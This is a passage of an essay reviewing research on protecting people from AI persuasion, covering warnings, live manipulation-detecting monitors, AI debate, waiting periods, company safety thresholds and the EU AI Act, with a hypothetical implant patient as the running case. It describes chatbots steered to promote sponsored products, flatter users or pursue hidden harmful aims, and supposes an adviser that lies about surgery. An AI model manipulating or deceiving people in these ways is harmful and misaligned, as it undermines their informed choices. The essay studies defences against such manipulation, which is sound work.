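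A warning can help protect people from AI persuasion even if it doesn't identify the AI's aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI, some participants read that developers and users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may stress one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their political opinions by about 48%, though this was only about two points because the conversations had modest effects even without it. The warning didn't clearly reduce their trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the AI would argue gave no clear extra protection.

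Warnings seem to reduce persuasion less when the arguments are about conspiracy theories. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling believers about the AI's aim made little difference to how far their belief fell, and the warning probably did not halve the AI's effect.

One possible reason is that much of the persuasion on policy comes from a one-sided choice of facts. A warned listener can allow for that, as the judge allows for the prosecutor's choice of investigation, but evidence against a false conspiracy theory is still good evidence after the listener does so. If so, a warning would help Ruth against an adviser that left out the bad trials but would do little against one with a sound case. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differed in their AI models and participants.

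A shopping experiment gave a less encouraging result. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of those using an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Among chatbot users who were warned about the promotion and saw the sponsored books labelled, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that may be due to chance. Perhaps people who have no particular book in mind see little reason to reject one because somebody paid to promote it. Ruth starts with a strong preference, so a warning might give her more reason to resist.

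### Learning the tricks, or seeing them as they happen

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion, much as vaccination builds resistance to disease, by learning to answer a weakened form of an argument or trick before they met the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating to about 5.4 million YouTube users. It also cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments that the training hadn't covered.

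Briefing people beforehand in this way had no significant effect in a small trial with chatbots. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. People without protection accepted its steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. When a separate AI watched the conversation and warned them as each trick appeared, the rate fell to 53.7%. When people had to write a response to each live warning, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly lower than with no protection.

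With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a useful effect of briefing. It is harder to dismiss the finding that 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, though they could flag any they thought manipulative. People who received live warnings followed the chatbot less, but the warnings didn't significantly change how they flagged messages. Asking Ruth whether she can spot manipulation may therefore be a poor test of whether she can resist it.

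*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction. In the study, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, for instance to lead them into high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw a notice after the AI's third reply, warning that the AI might be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden motive it might serve.

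Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim in the unprotected group and 3.3 points in the protected one, a reduction of 78%. The protected group also thought the AI much less ethical and reliable. They were less inclined to follow its advice too, but this fell by less than their opinion of its character. They seldom confronted the AI in their messages. About 40% of the messages carried the conversation forward, 28% disputed what the AI had said, and fewer than 5% questioned its motives.

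An interface like this would be hard to build for Ruth. In the experiment, the AI chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read that plan. An adviser that meant to deceive her wouldn't supply that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, though two humans agreed with each other only moderately.

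Every AI in the trial had a harmful aim, so the result also can't show whether the tags made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Tags that put Ruth off good advice as well as bad would do her some harm. She would also see them every day for years, and people tend to stop noticing repeated warnings. If her adviser gave her all the evidence and stated its aim, an accurate detector would find nothing to tag.

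### A second AI arguing the other side

The theoretical case for rival persuaders left open how well they would protect a listener. Two experiments partly answer this, using questions that have correct answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

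People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing one adviser. Those with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. When the single adviser argued against a correct judgement, people abandoned that judgement about half the time.

Opposition also weakens good advice. A single adviser that was right corrected about 75% of the people who had been wrong, while debates corrected 33% to 62%, depending on how confident people had been at the start. If the implant would be good for Ruth, an opposing AI might keep her from realizing it.

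In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A single adviser produced no gain. Small groups that combined their judgements by a weighted vote reached 65.3%.

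The debaters in both experiments were copies of the same model, so they were about equally skilled. An opponent much weaker than Ruth's adviser might only make the adviser look more convincing. The questions also had answers that researchers could look up. A second AI could catch a false claim about removing the implant, but it couldn't look up whether Ruth should care less about approval. It is also unclear who would provide the opponent, since hardly anyone profits when she refuses. A hospital could do so by making such a debate a routine step before any elective brain operation.

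### Delay, and being asked twice

The effects of persuasion tend to fade, so Ruth would be safer if she had to wait before the operation or agree to it a second time.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long the wait would have to be. Suppose a man rates his willingness to have the implant at 45 out of 100 and would book the operation at anything above 50. One conversation raises his rating by 13 points, to 58. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 policy experiments, he will be at about 50, the threshold. If 15% remains after ten months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, he will be at 47 and will refuse. A one-month wait might be too short for him, but ten months would be long enough.

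The calculation assumes that nobody brings up the subject in the meantime. An adviser that raised it every week could keep him above 50 indefinitely, so a waiting period would work best if it also barred the persuader from discussing the subject.

It is also uncertain whether a decision about surgery fades as a policy opinion does. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of the AI that people felt they learned more from also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.85), but they were not clearly better or worse at getting people to sign (−0.16). If different parts of a conversation change opinions and actions, how quickly the effect on opinions fades is a poor guide to how quickly the effect on actions does.

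AI's effects on donations and on parents' vaccination plans had also largely disappeared when researchers checked again weeks or months later, which is mildly reassuring. But by then Ruth might have paid a deposit and told her friends, making it harder to withdraw. Her trust in the adviser wouldn't fade, because she would keep getting good advice about other things.

Asking people again straight away changes few decisions. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants chose an e-book and could then keep it or exchange it for $1. About a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, and offered the exchange again. Among people whose chatbot had actively promoted books, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points, meaning roughly one keeper in seven gave the book up. People might reconsider an implant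 more carefully than a book worth about a dollar, but the result suggests that asking for a second signature the same afternoon would add little protection, even with full disclosure.

Medicine already uses delays before some procedures. When the US government pays for a sterilisation, the patient must normally sign the consent form at least 30 days beforehand. The government introduced this rule in the late 1970s, after doctors had sterilised many poor women without proper consent. British surgeons' professional standards recommend at least two weeks between the consultation and cosmetic surgery. Both delays are short compared with the time persuasion took to fade in the policy experiments.

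The evidence that waiting changes medical decisions is limited. In 2016 Sarah Roberts and colleagues reported on women in Utah, where the law required a 72-hour wait before an abortion. Of those they could follow up, 86% had the abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Some of the 8% might have changed their minds without the law.

Delay can also stop people from getting what they firmly want. A 2010 American study followed women who had asked for sterilisation after giving birth but hadn't received it, in some cases because their consent forms weren't in order. Nearly half were pregnant within a year, about twice the rate among women who hadn't asked for sterilisation. Ruth would lose much less by waiting, because she isn't ill and could have the implant later.

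Second opinions seem to change more. A 2014 review led by Velma Payne found that between 10% and 62% of the second opinions patients sought led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Patients who seek a second opinion probably have more doubtful cases than those who don't. A second opinion would help Ruth most if it came from a doctor who had examined her and didn't rely on the same AI.

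### Thresholds set by AI companies

Besides warnings and delays, which help the listener, company rules can restrict the AI itself. The rule closest to the claim that an AI could be irresistible was in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023. A model reached the "critical" level of persuasion if its content could move almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to develop such a model further unless safeguards brought it below that level. The AI systems in the 2026 policy experiments are far below the critical level.

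The definition covered honest persuasion as well as trickery because it depended on what the content could achieve. Its weak point was the phrase about natural interest. Even if the adviser could persuade nearly everyone to have the implant, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the implant was against their interest, which Ruth and her adviser disagree about.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised framework concentrated on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address the risk of persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, including limits on political campaigning, which wouldn't apply to a medical device.

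Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a harmful-manipulation level to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. A campaign that deceived millions of people into having dangerous implants would probably meet that threshold, but misleading a single user would not.

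Honest persuasion is unlikely to count as manipulation, however effective it is. Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind treat rational persuasion as more benign than manipulation and do not address when it might do harm. A company could therefore find that its model was overwhelmingly persuasive and still conclude that it wasn't manipulative.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal ban on manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

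The Code of Practice is a voluntary document from 2025 that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess, focusing on influence over large populations or important decision-makers. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both Article 5 and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

Three versions of Ruth's adviser show how far the rules reach:

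| Rule | It lies about removing the implant, which then injures her | It tells her only true things in the implant's favour | It gives her all the evidence, and nearly everyone it talks to accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "critical" level, 2023–25 | Only if it could do this to almost anyone | Only if it could do this to almost anyone | Yes, if accepting is against people's interest |
| Google DeepMind's level | Only as part of large-scale harm | Possibly, at the same scale | Probably not |
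| Article 5 | Yes | Possibly, if significant harm is likely | Probably not |
| Article 50 | Requires only that she know it is an AI | The same | The same |
| Code of Practice | Only as part of wider influence | Possibly, at the same scale | Unclear, because persuasion is one of the means it lists |

A test based on harm is especially hard to apply when the change alters what a person wants. Suppose the adviser misled Ruth about the implant, but the operation went well and left her content. She would not want to complain, and a court would have to find that she had been significantly harmed even though she denied it. The court could look at what she had said before the operation, but it would then have to decide whether to believe those statements or her later ones.

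Lawmakers could avoid that question by regulating the procedure, requiring a wait of several months with an independent doctor and a second consent at the end. The rule would apply whether or not the adviser had been honest, so nobody would first have to prove manipulation or decide whether the implant was good for her. It would also delay people who had wanted the implant all along.
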